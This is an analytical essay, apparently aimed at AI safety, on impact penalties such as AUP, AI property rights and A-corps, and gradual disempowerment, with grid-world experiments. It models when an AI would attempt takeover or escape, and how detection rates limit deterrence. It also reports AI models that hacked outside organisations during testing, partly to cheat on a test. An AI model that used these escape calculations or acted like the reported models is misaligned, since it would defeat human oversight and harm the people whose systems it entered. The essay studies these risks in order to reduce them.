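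The UK Supreme Court's *JSC BTA Bank (Respondent) v Khrapunov (Appellant)* (2018) restated the principle that people may advance their own interests by lawful means even if they can foresee that others will suffer. They lose this protection if they use unlawful means, or if they combine with others mainly to injure someone. The bank alleged that its former chairman had embezzled about $6 billion and that a son-in-law had helped to hide assets from a court order. The judges held that these acts, if proved, would amount to an unlawful conspiracy, because defying the order was a crime.

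The rule about intention matters for agents that gather resources for some other purpose. Such an agent buys a rival's shop because the shop is useful, and the rival's disappearance is incidental. Two traders with a grudge against the rival would face more legal risk than an agent indifferent to everyone, even if the agent went on to buy every shop on the street.

### Winning a monopoly and taking one

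Competition law restricts more conduct than the *Mogul* judges did, but in the United States it does not prohibit a dominant position in itself. The Sherman Act of 1890 makes it an offence to monopolise a market. In *United States v. Grinnell Corp.* (1966), the Supreme Court held that the offence requires both monopoly power and its wilful acquisition or maintenance. A company that becomes a monopolist through a better product, business skill or historical accident commits no offence.

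Grinnell itself lost. Through its subsidiaries it had more than 87% of the national market for a type of monitored alarm service, and the Court counted its purchases of three alarm companies among the means by which it had gained that power, along with restrictive agreements and pricing practices. Buying competitors is therefore not the same, in US law, as outdoing them. The hardware shop's purchase is safe because the shop remains a small part of its market, and not because every voluntary sale is lawful. (Merger control can also stop large purchases before they happen.)

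The Supreme Court gave an economic reason for tolerating monopoly in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). A customer of a competing telephone company had complained that Verizon gave competitors poor access to its network. The Court rejected the claim and wrote that a firm may lawfully hold monopoly power and charge monopoly prices unless it also engages in anticompetitive conduct. It reasoned that the prospect of charging such prices, at least for a while, attracts skilled businesses and encourages them to take risks. On this reasoning, the power that AUP penalises is part of the reward for good work.

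European Union law also permits dominance. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits only its abuse, but "abuse" covers more than monopolisation does in the United States. It includes imposing unfair prices, so a dominant company can break the law simply by charging too much. In *Continental Can* (1973), the Court of Justice held that a dominant company can abuse its position by buying a competitor. In *Michelin* (1983), it held that such a company has a special responsibility not to let its conduct impair competition.

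Under EU law, the same purchase can be lawful for a small company and abusive for a dominant one. Of the rules described here, this one comes closest to an impact measure, because the company's market position helps determine whether the purchase is allowed. But the rule applies only above a threshold of market power, while AUP penalises an agent's gains however little power it already has.

### What each act is worth after sanctions

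Suppose buying the rival and stealing equivalent assets would each bring the business 12, after the costs of the act itself. A thief has a 40% chance of a fine of 50, so the expected fine is 20. Overloading the lift saves 4 on this week's delivery, but the business must then pay the neighbour 15 in damages.

| Action | Gain before sanctions | Expected sanction | Value after sanctions | AUP score |
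| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (c) Buy the rival | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0.5 |
| (d) Steal equivalent assets | 12 | 20 | −8 | 0.5 |
| (e) Ruin the lift | 4 | 15 | −11 | 0.5 |

Liability deters two of the three acts that AUP penalises, but the third, buying the rival, is profitable. An agent that wants profit will therefore buy the rival and avoid the other two acts.

AUP alone would sort these acts poorly. If the agent's reward is in the same units as the gains, the penalty subtracts half of λ from each gain. The lift stops being worthwhile once λ passes 8, but the purchase and the theft both remain worthwhile until λ passes 24, so no value of λ stops the theft and permits the purchase. If AUP is combined with sanctions, the sanctions already make the theft and the damage unprofitable, so in this example the penalty can only add a limit on the purchase.

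The sanctions work only if they are enforced often enough. Theft becomes worthwhile if the chance of a fine falls below 24% (12/50), and ruining the lift becomes worthwhile if the neighbour collects damages less than about 27% of the time. An agent that is better than a human at avoiding detection could bring the chances below these levels without any change in the law.

The theft keeps its AUP score of 0.5 only if the owner pays the fine and the agent's working funds are untouched. The agent then has a reason to avoid the fine only if its reward includes the owner's losses. A fine of 50 also does little to deter a business with assets of 5.

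### Who ends up with the wealth

Over many decisions, profits and losses also change who has money to invest. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that businesses that happen to behave as if maximising returns will prosper and expand, while others lose resources. Economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley gave the name "market selection hypothesis" to the idea that markets move wealth towards rational decision-makers, and have spent decades working out when it is true.

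*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) begins with a simple market in which traders bet each period on which of two events will happen. Each trader spends a fixed fraction of their wealth and bets the rest, dividing it according to how likely they think each event is. If, for example, they bet on whether each winter will be harsh or mild, and 70% of winters are harsh, trader A might know this while trader B thinks the chance is 50%. After each harsh winter, the ratio of A's wealth to B's rises by a factor of 70/50, or 1.4. After each mild one, it changes by a factor of 30/50, or 0.6. If 35 of the next 50 winters are harsh, A's wealth relative to B's will be about 61 times what it was at the start, even though neither trader has learned anything or changed strategy.

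Traders also differ in patience. The discount factor β, between 0 and 1, is the weight that a trader gives to next period's consumption relative to this period's, and in this market it is also the fraction of wealth that the trader saves. Blume and Easley combine the two traits in a survival index:

survival index = log β − (distance of the trader's beliefs from the truth)

The distance is relative entropy, a standard measure of error in probabilities, and is zero for a trader whose beliefs are correct. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually vanishes, meaning that their consumption shrinks towards zero. Patience can make up for inaccurate beliefs. If the true chance of a harsh winter is 70%, a trader who puts it at 60% and has a β of 0.99 has an index of about −0.03. A trader who correctly puts it at 70% but has a β of 0.95 has an index of about −0.05, and so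 vanishes in a market with the first trader.

The index does not depend on how much satisfaction a trader gets from consumption. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved the result for a broad class of economies with complete markets, where discount factors and beliefs alone determine who survives. In this sense markets favour accumulators whatever their goals, although the theorem covers a narrow range of goals. In the 2008 version, every trader wants more of the same good, and their goals differ only in how quickly they tire of it. But the equations do not depend on what a trader does with the good after acquiring it, so it is reasonable to expect a similar result for agents with stranger aims.

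In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, Blume and Easley (2002) found a related result for businesses that can grow only by reinvesting their own earnings. Survival depends on the owners' discount factors and the returns their firms earn, and again not on what the owners enjoy. Between two equally patient owners, the one whose firm maximises profit drives out the other if its returns are consistently higher.

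This puts developers who restrain their own agents at a disadvantage. Suppose two agents have the same beliefs and earn the same returns, but an impact penalty leads one to reinvest 95% of its wealth each period while the other reinvests 99%. After 100 periods, the unrestrained agent's wealth relative to the other's grows about 62-fold. If customers and investors don't value the restraint, the restrained agent eventually has a negligible share of the market.

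How far this applies to real markets is much less certain. *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (Blume and Easley, 2010) lists the conditions under which selection for correct beliefs can fail: incomplete markets, consumption that grows too quickly, and a correlation between traders' patience and their beliefs.

In incomplete markets, optimists can bid up the price of an asset so far that better-informed traders sensibly spend their money instead of investing it. The optimists end up with the wealth because they save more, even though their beliefs are less accurate. But the 2008 survey also describes a model by Beker and Chattopadhyay in which the market drives out a trader who is both accurate and patient. In a fast-growing economy, traders' attitudes to uneven consumption also matter. Those who mind it less gain an advantage that increases with the growth rate, and they can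 outlast traders with a higher survival index.

The results for businesses are fragile too. Blume and Easley's 2002 model can cycle indefinitely instead of settling down, and in one of their examples the economy produces less than its technology allows. When they add investors with differing expectations, mistaken investors can grow richer and keep unprofitable firms alive. The 2008 survey also reports Dutta and Radner's result that firms that maximise expected dividends almost surely fail in finite time, while firms following other rules have a chance of surviving indefinitely.

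All real economies have incomplete markets, so the theorems do not establish that patient accumulators will end up with most of the wealth. A business that reinvests more will still tend to outgrow an otherwise similar one, a more modest claim that is hard to dispute and does not depend on the theorems.

### The cost of charging for growth

A defender of the existing rules can accept all this and still oppose a charge on growth, because most growth comes from doing something useful. Suppose the rival's owner wants to retire. The shop is worth 40 to the owner and 62 to the agent's business, and they agree on a price of 50. The seller gains 10 and the buyer gains 12. A charge of more than 22 would prevent the deal at any price, and their combined gain of 22 would be lost. A tax would at least raise revenue from deals that still went ahead, but an impact penalty raises none because it is only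 a number in the agent's reward.

The same applies when the agent learns to fit kitchens well or finds a cheaper supplier. In each case the agent becomes more capable by getting better at serving customers, so a penalty that removes the gain in capability also discourages the better service.

Greenwald and Stiglitz give a rule for how large a charge should be, which AUP lacks. Their example is a tax on alcohol that reduces car accidents. The first small increase is worthwhile because it prevents some accidents and barely distorts anyone's choices. Each further increase takes more enjoyment from drinkers, and the tax should stop rising when that extra loss equals the extra benefit from fewer accidents. By this standard, the charge for buying a rival should reflect the uncompensated harm to others, which is close to zero for a small hardware shop and could be very large for a company buying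 its last competitor.

Lee and Zeckhauser argue that people without insurance usually put too many resources into protecting themselves against bad outcomes, and that a strongly progressive income tax may make this worse. A penalty that rises with an agent's gains could have the same effect on businesses, which is a reason for caution about such penalties.

The defence is persuasive only while someone can make the agent pay for harm, so it fails for an agent that has become too powerful to correct. Any charge would have to come before that happens, based on the probability of such an outcome. If the harm would be 10 million and the purchase has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to it, the charge should be 10 and the sale should still go ahead. At three in a million, the charge is 30 and the sale should not happen. Nobody can yet estimate such probabilities well enough to tell the two cases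 apart.

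## Whether lawful wealth keeps an AI within the law

Penalising an AI for accumulating resources makes sense only if a richer AI is more dangerous. Some people who worry about AI risk think that, up to a point, wealth makes an AI less dangerous, because an AI with property has something to lose and one with a good income has less reason to take by force what it could buy.

In the simplest version of the argument, an AI that wants nothing but paperclips takes a job and buys them with its wages instead of stealing them. As it becomes more capable, it earns higher wages, so the lawful route becomes more rewarding. A takeover could fail or be discovered while the AI was still recruiting allies, and the fighting would destroy some of what the AI hoped to gain. People would then only have to make trade a better deal for the AI than force, without having to give it their own values.

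Whether lawful wealth keeps an AI within the law depends on the AI being able to keep what it earns, which the law does not currently allow. It also depends on the AI's wages rising faster than its chances of a successful takeover, since the skill that earns it more money would improve those chances too.

### Turning one conflict into many trades

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) work through the argument as a series of games. They consider an AI of roughly human ability whose goals only partly match its owner's. The law treats the AI as property, so the owner may switch it off, retrain it or take everything it earns. The threat of fines does not deter such an AI, because it already expects to lose everything.

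In the opening game, each side either attacks, meaning it tries to disempower the other for good, or ignores the other. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The AI and humans face a prisoner's dilemma. If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same holds for humans. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

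Giving the AI a right against deletion may not help. Salib and Goldstein model such a right as a transfer from humans to an AI that obeys them. The AI obeys only if the transfer is above 1,000, its payoff from fighting back. Humans must also keep more than 3,000 of the 5,000 they get from a one-sided attack, or they would rather leave the AI alone, and it would then attack. A transfer of 1,500 meets both conditions, but if a one-sided attack brings in only 3,999, no transfer can meet both. Humans also give something up for as long as the right lasts, so the AI has reason to doubt that they will keep honouring it.

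Contracts are different because both sides gain. Suppose a buyer and a seller each get 3 from an honest deal and 1 from no deal, while a cheat gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. Without courts, both cheat. If the victim can sue, the cheat ends up with only 2, less than from an honest deal. A court could enforce a contract to supply a vaccine design in return for computing time, but not a peace treaty between humanity and an AI, since the loser might not survive to sue. At 3 a round, each side has earned 5,001 after 1,667 rounds, more than it could have gained by attacking.

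Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, and write that including it would generally just require more rounds. That is true only of very patient agents. If δ is the weight an agent gives to the next round relative to this one, then:

value of trading forever = 3 / (1 − δ)

The total value of trade exceeds 5,000 only if the discount factor δ is above 0.9994. At δ = 0.999, the total never passes 3,000, however long trade continues. Even a perfectly patient AI would discount future rounds if it might be replaced before they happen. If a round lasts a day, a 20% chance of replacement per year is roughly enough to make attacking the better choice. Salib and Goldstein point out that software companies routinely retire old versions.

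The model also fixes an attacker's total at 5,000 no matter when it attacks, as if attacking wiped out all earlier earnings. An AI that could keep its savings through a conflict would not risk losing them by attacking, so only the prospect of future trade would restrain it.

Even when trade is worth more than attacking, trading with someone who is about to attack is unsafe. Suppose future trade is worth 6,000 to the AI, and humans will attack with probability q. Trading is then worth 6,000 × (1 − q), and attacking is worth 1,000 × q + 5,000 × (1 − q). Trading is better only if q is below one half. If trade is worth 5,100, q must be below about 9%. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, while AIs are still weak and people could exploit them, because giving up that chance would be a believable sign of good intentions.

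They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who traded Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. However, these groups had similar abilities and would remain useful to each other, whereas an AI might stop needing people.

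### When people have nothing left to sell

Trade can continue despite a large gap in ability. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, while an accountant takes an hour and charges $300. Doing the return herself would cost the lawyer $500 in billable time, so she hires the accountant. An AI might likewise pay people to maintain its servers because its own computing time was too valuable to use on the job.

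This works only if people don't use up whatever the AI is short of. People can live without advanced chips, so an AI short of chips might gladly hire people. But people need energy to live, so they would compete with an AI short of energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply.

Guive Assadi, chief of staff at the AI company Mechanize, argues that AI property rights could protect people's wealth even if people were no longer useful. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he imagines people living off their land and shares while AIs do all the work. In this scenario, the AIs leave people's wealth alone because taking it would make all property less secure, including their own.

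Assadi compares the situation with Alaska, whose property is worth roughly a trillion dollars. The other 49 US states have the votes to amend the constitution and the strength to take everything Alaskans own. Assadi argues that they hold back because every other owner would then fear losing their own property and stop investing in it. Assadi says that after the Bolsheviks confiscated most of Russia's land and factories, industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%.

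The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that property rights are valuable because they encourage owners to do useful things. If people produce nothing, AIs could take their property and still respect the property of everyone who works. Assadi replied that today's productive AIs will become obsolete too. If there are weak, medium and strong AIs, the weak ones know that newer models will eventually make them as useless as people, so they have reason to oppose a rule that takes property from the useless.

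The reply assumes that AIs keep improving and that owners cannot upgrade the old ones. It also assumes that the weak AIs would see themselves as in the same position as people. They could instead prefer a rule that protects only retired AIs. If every AI expected the others to respect that rule, taking human property would not make their own less secure. Assadi thinks such a rule would not be viable. The Alaskan comparison gives limited support for this view, because a Texan is far more like an Alaskan than an AI is like a person.

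### Giving the law something to take

The law can use property as leverage over an AI even if the AI owns none itself. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that people own and AI agents run. It could hold assets, make contracts and be sued.

The proposal first addresses the difficulty of tracing an AI's actions to a human owner. Suppose an AI assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection, the copies consult other companies' models, and one of these breaks into a defence contractor's network. By the time investigators arrive, the copies no longer exist. Under the proposal, every legally recognised action would carry the A-corp's digital certificate. A managing AI could permit one copy to inspect settings and another to spend up to $100. Anything a copy did under the certificate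 would count as the A-corp's own act, which investigators could trace to a human owner.

The certificate also makes it possible to punish the agent through its assets. Arbel and colleagues argue that resources are a hard constraint on any agent, because an AI without computing power cannot run. They therefore treat instrumental convergence, usually cited as a reason to fear that AIs will gather resources, as a reason to expect that AIs will obey the law to avoid losing those resources. An AI that manages an A-corp only has to recognise that damages would leave less money for its own goal, even if it does not care about the people it might harm.

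Competition should strengthen the effect. An A-corp whose managers hand control to copies with other aims will waste its money and fail. The survivors should be those that act as if they had a single set of goals, which makes them easier to deter. As in the economic theories of market selection, those goals need not be good.

Human owners would lose at most what they had invested, unless they had done something wrong themselves or a court set the limit aside, for example because the A-corp had too little capital. Arbel and colleagues see no point in punishing owners for harm they could not have prevented. But if the owner is protected and the A-corp has almost no assets, a court can take little from anyone.

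Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it has too little money to pay the damages it owes. Salib and Goldstein cite Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) on how a lack of capital affects the incentives that liability creates. An A-corp with assets of 10 that causes 100 of harm can lose only 10, even if the damages are raised to 1,000.

AI agents that own nothing are the extreme case. According to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in July that three of its models had hacked into three outside organisations during testing, days after OpenAI disclosed that its system had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup. In DT Next's *Loss of control*, Nate Soares, who runs a nonprofit that studies risks from superintelligence, said these were crimes "a human would be strongly punished for". The models had no money to pay a fine, but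 the incidents don't show that having money would have deterred them, since OpenAI's models were trying to cheat on a test and may not have considered penalties at all.

### A threshold for staying lawful

A simple model brings wealth and the chance of escape together. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose an agent holds wealth W and could break with the law to seize control of everything, which is worth 1,000. It succeeds with probability p, and if it fails it loses all it has. Breaking the law is then worth p × 1,000 on average, so:

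the agent stays lawful if W ≥ p × 1,000

| Wealth (W) | Chance of escaping the law (p) | Average value of breaking it | What the agent does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.02 | 20 | Breaks the law |
| 100 | 0.05 | 50 | Stays lawful |
| 300 | 0.5 | 500 | Breaks the law |

The agent with 10 is close to judgment-proof. It has only a 2% chance of success, but so little to lose that the attempt is worthwhile. The agent with 100 has a better chance and still obeys the law, as one would expect from the A-corp argument.

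A heavy fine could give that agent a reason to break the law. If a court took 60 of its 100 and its chance of escape stayed at 5%, the agent would have 40 left, less than the 50 it could expect from breaking the law. A court that wants to keep such an agent lawful must either leave it with more than it could expect from breaking the law or shut it down.

The third result depends mostly on how quickly the chance of escape, p, rises with wealth. Between the second and third rows, wealth triples while p rises tenfold. If p had only tripled, to 15%, breaking the law would be worth 150 and the agent would stay lawful. An agent with 300 breaks the law only if p is above 30%. Nobody has measured how p rises with wealth, and it must depend on what the money can buy. A chain of data centres might help an agent a great deal in evading a government, unlike a chain of hardware shops.

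The result also depends on how much a conflict would destroy. If fighting ruined 40% of the prize, an even chance of the remaining 600 would be worth 300, and the agent would have nothing to gain. Expected growth would also discourage fighting, because an agent that expected its 300 to double lawfully would be giving up 600 for a gamble worth 500.

The agent's attitude to risk matters at least as much. The model assumes that the agent values the thousandth unit of wealth as highly as the first. If its satisfaction instead rose with the square root of its wealth, 300 would be worth about 17.3 to it and an even chance of 1,000 about 15.8, so it would stay lawful. An agent with 10 would still take that chance, because 10 would be worth only about 3.2 to it. An agent that cared only about total control would place no value on 300, or even 900, so property would not restrain it from taking any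 chance of total control.

### The clash with impact penalties

AUP, an impact measure that penalises changes in an agent's abilities, discourages the holdings this argument relies on. If AUP keeps an agent's holdings at 10, the agent never acquires the 100 that would give it a reason to obey the law.

AUP also gives the same score to the step that makes this agent safer and the step that makes it more dangerous. Attainable utility counts what an agent could do illegally as well as lawfully. If the auxiliary goals depend on how much the agent could end up controlling, the three positions in the table have attainable utilities of 20, 100 and 500. Moving from the first to the second scores (100 − 20)/20 = 4, and moving from the second to the third scores (500 − 100)/100 = 4.

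A defender of AUP could reply that the poor agent's crime fails 98 times in 100, and people can then correct the agent. Letting agents grow is safer only if they stop growing in time. Suppose people let every agent reach 100, but some slip past and reach 300, where half escape. If more than 4% slip past, successful escapes become more common than if every agent had stayed at 10. So the choice between the two approaches depends partly on whether anyone can reliably keep an agent at 100.

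### Wealth that pays for a later break

Salib and Goldstein take seriously the objection that an AI could use its rights to fund a rebellion. It might trade peacefully for years, use the profits to buy computing power, weapons or influence, and attack once it no longer needed anyone. They reply that an AI strong enough to threaten people would attack immediately if it had no rights, so rights can only delay the conflict.

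They concede that the delay could be harmful, because people might have defeated the weaker AI and learned not to build another, but would get no second chance against the stronger one. In their model, rights increase the danger only when an AI is already a threat that people could still defeat, and rights then help it become so strong that it has nothing to fear from conflict and nothing to gain from trade.

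Their reply is less convincing for AIs that people can still control, which they say include current systems. They argue that if such an AI needed only money to become a threat, it could have got the money by persuading people or copying itself across the internet, so it was never really under control. This comes close to making it true by definition that money alone can't turn a controllable AI into a threat. But a shop agent might be harmless with one till and dangerous with a thousand, and its owner can decide not to give it more than one.

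Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AIs could not improve their own abilities without oversight, or invest in weapons or political influence, and they might have to report how they used their computing power. A violation might not have harmed anyone yet, so the penalty would depend on how far the violation helped the AI towards a position beyond anyone's control. This is similar to an impact penalty, but it would apply only to forbidden ways of gaining power.

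The judgment-proof problem limits such penalties too. Suppose the agent with 100 secretly rents servers abroad, which raises its chance of escape from 5% to 15%. Nobody is worse off today, so ordinary damages would be zero, but the agent's best option is now worth 150 instead of 100. Even the largest possible penalty, taking everything and shutting the agent down, deters the agent only if the authorities catch at least one such move in three.

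People can also make breaking the law less attractive to an AI by strengthening their own position. Salib and Goldstein suggest an off-switch that works only some of the time, or a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which might hurt an AI far more than it would hurt people. If such a system would destroy half the prize, the agent with 300 would stay lawful, because an even chance of winning the remaining half would be worth only 250.

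### Agents that misjudge their chances

Deterrence depends on how likely an agent thinks it is to escape. The agent with 100 stays lawful because it puts that chance at 5%. If it mistakenly put the chance at 15%, it would expect 150 from breaking the law, so it would break the law and probably fail. Its wealth protects people only against errors that leave its estimate below 10%.

One reply is that an AI clever enough to threaten a government should also be able to estimate its chances of success. Carlsmith (2024) makes roughly this assumption in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, treating the AI's view of its prospects as "at least decently well-calibrated", but notes that one could relax it. The assumption is plausible for tasks the AI can practise, but it can't practise a takeover. An AI that is excellent at mathematics may have little evidence about how armies or electricity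 grids would respond to its actions.

Human experts disagree widely about the same question. The Korea Times reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found early signs of the relevant abilities in current systems, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. Late in the year, Christiano (2026) argued in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that an out-of-control swarm of AIs could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. If experts disagree this much, at least some of them are badly wrong, and an AI could be too.

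Errors in the two directions do not cancel out, because an agent that overestimates its chances of success acts, while one that underestimates them does nothing. If 100 agents each had an independent 2% chance of making a large enough overestimate, the chance that at least one would act is about 87%. Copies of a single model would tend to make the same mistake, so attempts would be rarer but might involve all the copies at once. Most overconfident attempts would fail, and a failed attempt might serve as a warning but could still do a lot of damage.

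### Losing control with no law broken

All of these arguments define success as the AI obeying the law. In the threshold model, an agent with 900 stays lawful even if it would get away with breaking the law nine times out of ten, because doing so would leave it with 900 on average, which it already has. By that definition the agent is a success, even though it controls nine tenths of everything.

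Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human control through many ordinary steps, none of which has to be illegal or hostile. Suppose AI-run businesses begin with 1% of all wealth and grow by 10% a year, while everyone else's wealth grows by 3%. After about 70 years, they hold half. Each purchase could be as lawful as the hardware shop's purchase of its rival. Courts would then have no grounds to intervene, and people might never decide to give up control.

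Deterrence can even speed this up. To explain why rivals bargain, Salib and Goldstein give an example in which war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% of the original resources from fighting, so both prefer a peaceful division that gives them more than that. But if the AI's chance of winning rises to 90%, it can expect 72% from fighting and people only 8%, so peace is possible only if the AI gets at least 72%. As the AI grows stronger, it can demand more without starting a war.

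Arbel and colleagues list gradual disempowerment among the objections to A-corps. Their design offers some protection, since people would own every A-corp and receive its profits. But ownership protects people less if they cannot understand the business or replace the AI that runs it. Assadi's proposal goes further by having AIs own wealth themselves while people live as investors. People might live comfortably that way, and Salib and Goldstein likewise think trade with AIs could make people immensely wealthy.

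How comfortable it remained would depend on who made the rules. Humans could keep the vote for themselves and tax AI-run businesses. Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies and non-citizens often have secure contracts and property without political rights. But a government that got most of its revenue from AI-run businesses would find it hard to refuse their demands, even if AIs could not vote. A ban on political spending would address only the most visible kind of influence.

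The objection is weakest where AI-run businesses compete with one another and people can easily replace the agents in charge. A 50% share spread over a million rival firms is very different from 50% held by one agent and its copies. The A-corp proposal might help keep rival firms separate, because each A-corp would have its own assets to protect.

### Whether an AI would want that much power

An agent that could break the law successfully might still not want to. Tarsney studies how well we can predict an agent's behaviour without knowing its goals. The analysis models this ignorance by choosing the goals at random, so that every possible goal has some chance and no outcome is favoured in advance. On this approach too, instrumental convergence is most predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

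Suppose an agent's goal assigns each of ten possible outcomes a random value between 0 and 1. Its lawful wealth lets it choose among three of them, and the best of three is worth 3/4 on average. Absolute power would let it choose among all ten, the best of which is worth 10/11 on average. If a failed attempt is worth nothing, an agent with average values should try for absolute power only if its chance of success is above 82.5%. If lawful wealth let it choose among nine outcomes, that threshold would rise to 99%. But if success were certain, absolute power would be at least as good as lawful wealth for every possible goal.

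This supports the property-rights case more than the threshold model does, because it limits how much an agent can want. Which picture is more accurate depends on whether training produces agents that a good lawful outcome would largely satisfy. Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI risk relies heavily on the assumption that AIs could take over very easily and in many ways. Without it, an AI's choice involves much more complicated trade-offs.

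Thorstad doubts that agents will pursue power just because it is useful. He argues that predicting a catastrophe also requires showing that a wide range of agents would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity. Most people would find world domination unappealing even if they could have it.

Evidence that AIs have slightly wrong goals does not close this gap. An AI that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but hardly a threat. It would become a threat only if it cared far too little about people losing control, or so much about tea that nothing else mattered. Thorstad argues that language models are less likely to have such crude goals because they understand what people mean. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

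The July 2026 hacks weaken this part of the argument, because they show that models can give the right answer about harming people and still break into a company's servers to cheat on a test. But the hacks are not evidence that the models want to rule. Christiano thinks the attack on Hugging Face followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, but that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over fully.

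Thorstad's argument is about agents that would accept a catastrophe for the sake of power. It is less reassuring about gradual disempowerment, which can happen even if no agent would accept a catastrophe.

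## Experiments with impact penalties

Researchers have tested impact penalties since the late 2010s, mostly in small games where an agent can break things but cannot buy anything. In several of these games, a penalty prevented damage with little loss in task performance. These experiments provide much less evidence about whether a penalty would restrain an agent that gains resources and power through lawful trade.

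### Five grid worlds

The earliest results are now history. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) on small maps where the agent moves one square at a time. The agent earned a reward of 1 for completing its task. Each of the five maps also contained a side effect that the reward ignored:

- **Crate:** the direct route pushes a crate into a corner, where it stays for good.
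- **Person:** the direct route runs into someone pacing back and forth.
- **Off-switch:** the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables a switch.
- **Vase:** the agent earns its reward by saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, and should not put it back afterwards.
- **Pallet:** a pallet is moving towards a person, and the agent should not block it.

By default, the penalty used 30 auxiliary goals, each giving every possible state of the map a random value between 0 and 1. In the crate world, five goals were enough to protect the crate. Turner and colleagues took this as evidence that abilities rise and fall together. Otherwise, they would have expected to need an enormous number of random goals before one protected the crate.

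"Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation" compared AUP with several variants, with relative reachability (the earlier penalty on losing access to states) and with an agent that had no penalty.

| Method | How it works | Tasks failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUP with planning | Looks several steps ahead, penalises gains and losses | None |
| Model-free AUP | Compares only one step ahead | Off-switch |
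| Losses-only AUP | Ignores gains | Off-switch |
| Starting-state AUP | Compares with the initial position | Off-switch, pallet |
| Inaction AUP | Compares with never having acted | Vase |
| Relative reachability | Ignores gains, compares with never having acted | Off-switch, vase |
| No penalty | Pursues reward only | Crate, person, off-switch |

The variant that penalised only losses passed four tasks and failed one, the off-switch task. The only support these tests give for penalising gains therefore comes from that map, where the gain is staying switched on. None of the maps contains anything an agent could acquire and use later.

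The planning agents also had perfect models of their worlds, which no business has. The model-free agent, which learned by trial and error, disabled the off-switch because its one-step comparison left out most of the gain. It left the switch alone only when λ, the weight on the penalty, was above 1.

But at that weight, agents stopped finishing their tasks. Reaching the goal square ended the episode and the agent could achieve nothing afterwards, so the penalty equalled its full scale and the net reward was 1 − λ. That is 0.33 at the default λ of 0.67 but −0.5 at a λ of 1.5, whereas an agent that waits incurs no penalty. No value of λ let the model-free agent pass all five tests. The exact cut-off is specific to the game, though, because an agent running a shop doesn't lose all its abilities when it makes a sale.

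### SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states, compared with dozens in the grid worlds. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. An agent earns reward by building grey patterns or removing red ones, and may destroy green patterns in the process. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), their paper on the game, says that impact measures such as AUP need more research before anyone can apply them to large, changing worlds.

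Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried AUP there with a single auxiliary goal, which was to maximise a number produced by a small neural network. They trained the network to compress each view of the game into that number, but did not choose what it stood for. The agent explored at random for 100,000 steps to train the network, then spent a million steps learning how high it could push the number. It then usually trained on the real task, with the penalty, for another 3.9 million steps.

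They measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of each game with how those cells would have looked if the agent had never acted. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
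| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

The penalty reduced damage in every task and reward in only one. It was less effective in other runs of the first task, on newly generated maps, where the agent earned 98% of the reward with just over half the side effects.

It is surprising that a penalty would ever increase reward. Turner and colleagues suspect that it happened to guide the agent's learning, and accept that a penalty might still reduce reward for an agent that already plays optimally. The finding that the penalty took away little reward may therefore not hold for an agent that is already good at its task. The penalty's weight, λ, mattered here too. The agent became more cautious when they raised the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5, and it stopped moving altogether at higher values.

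Agents with a cruder penalty, on any cell that differed from its starting state, did less damage than AUP agents in two of the tasks but earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, these agents usually earned nothing. In a market, where prices and rivals change constantly, an agent penalised for all change would probably do just as badly.

SafeLife provides little evidence about accumulation because its side-effect score covers only green cells. The formula penalised gains in ability, but the study didn't report whether agents gained less ability as a result. One arbitrary auxiliary goal is also a poor proxy for power, which is an average over many goals, and using four or eight goals gave surprisingly poor results. Turner and colleagues think one goal was enough because wrecking patterns makes most goals harder to achieve. Money makes most goals easier to achieve, so a penalty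 based on one goal might also detect a profitable purchase, but this can't be tested in SafeLife, which has no purchases.

### Power and money in MACHIAVELLI

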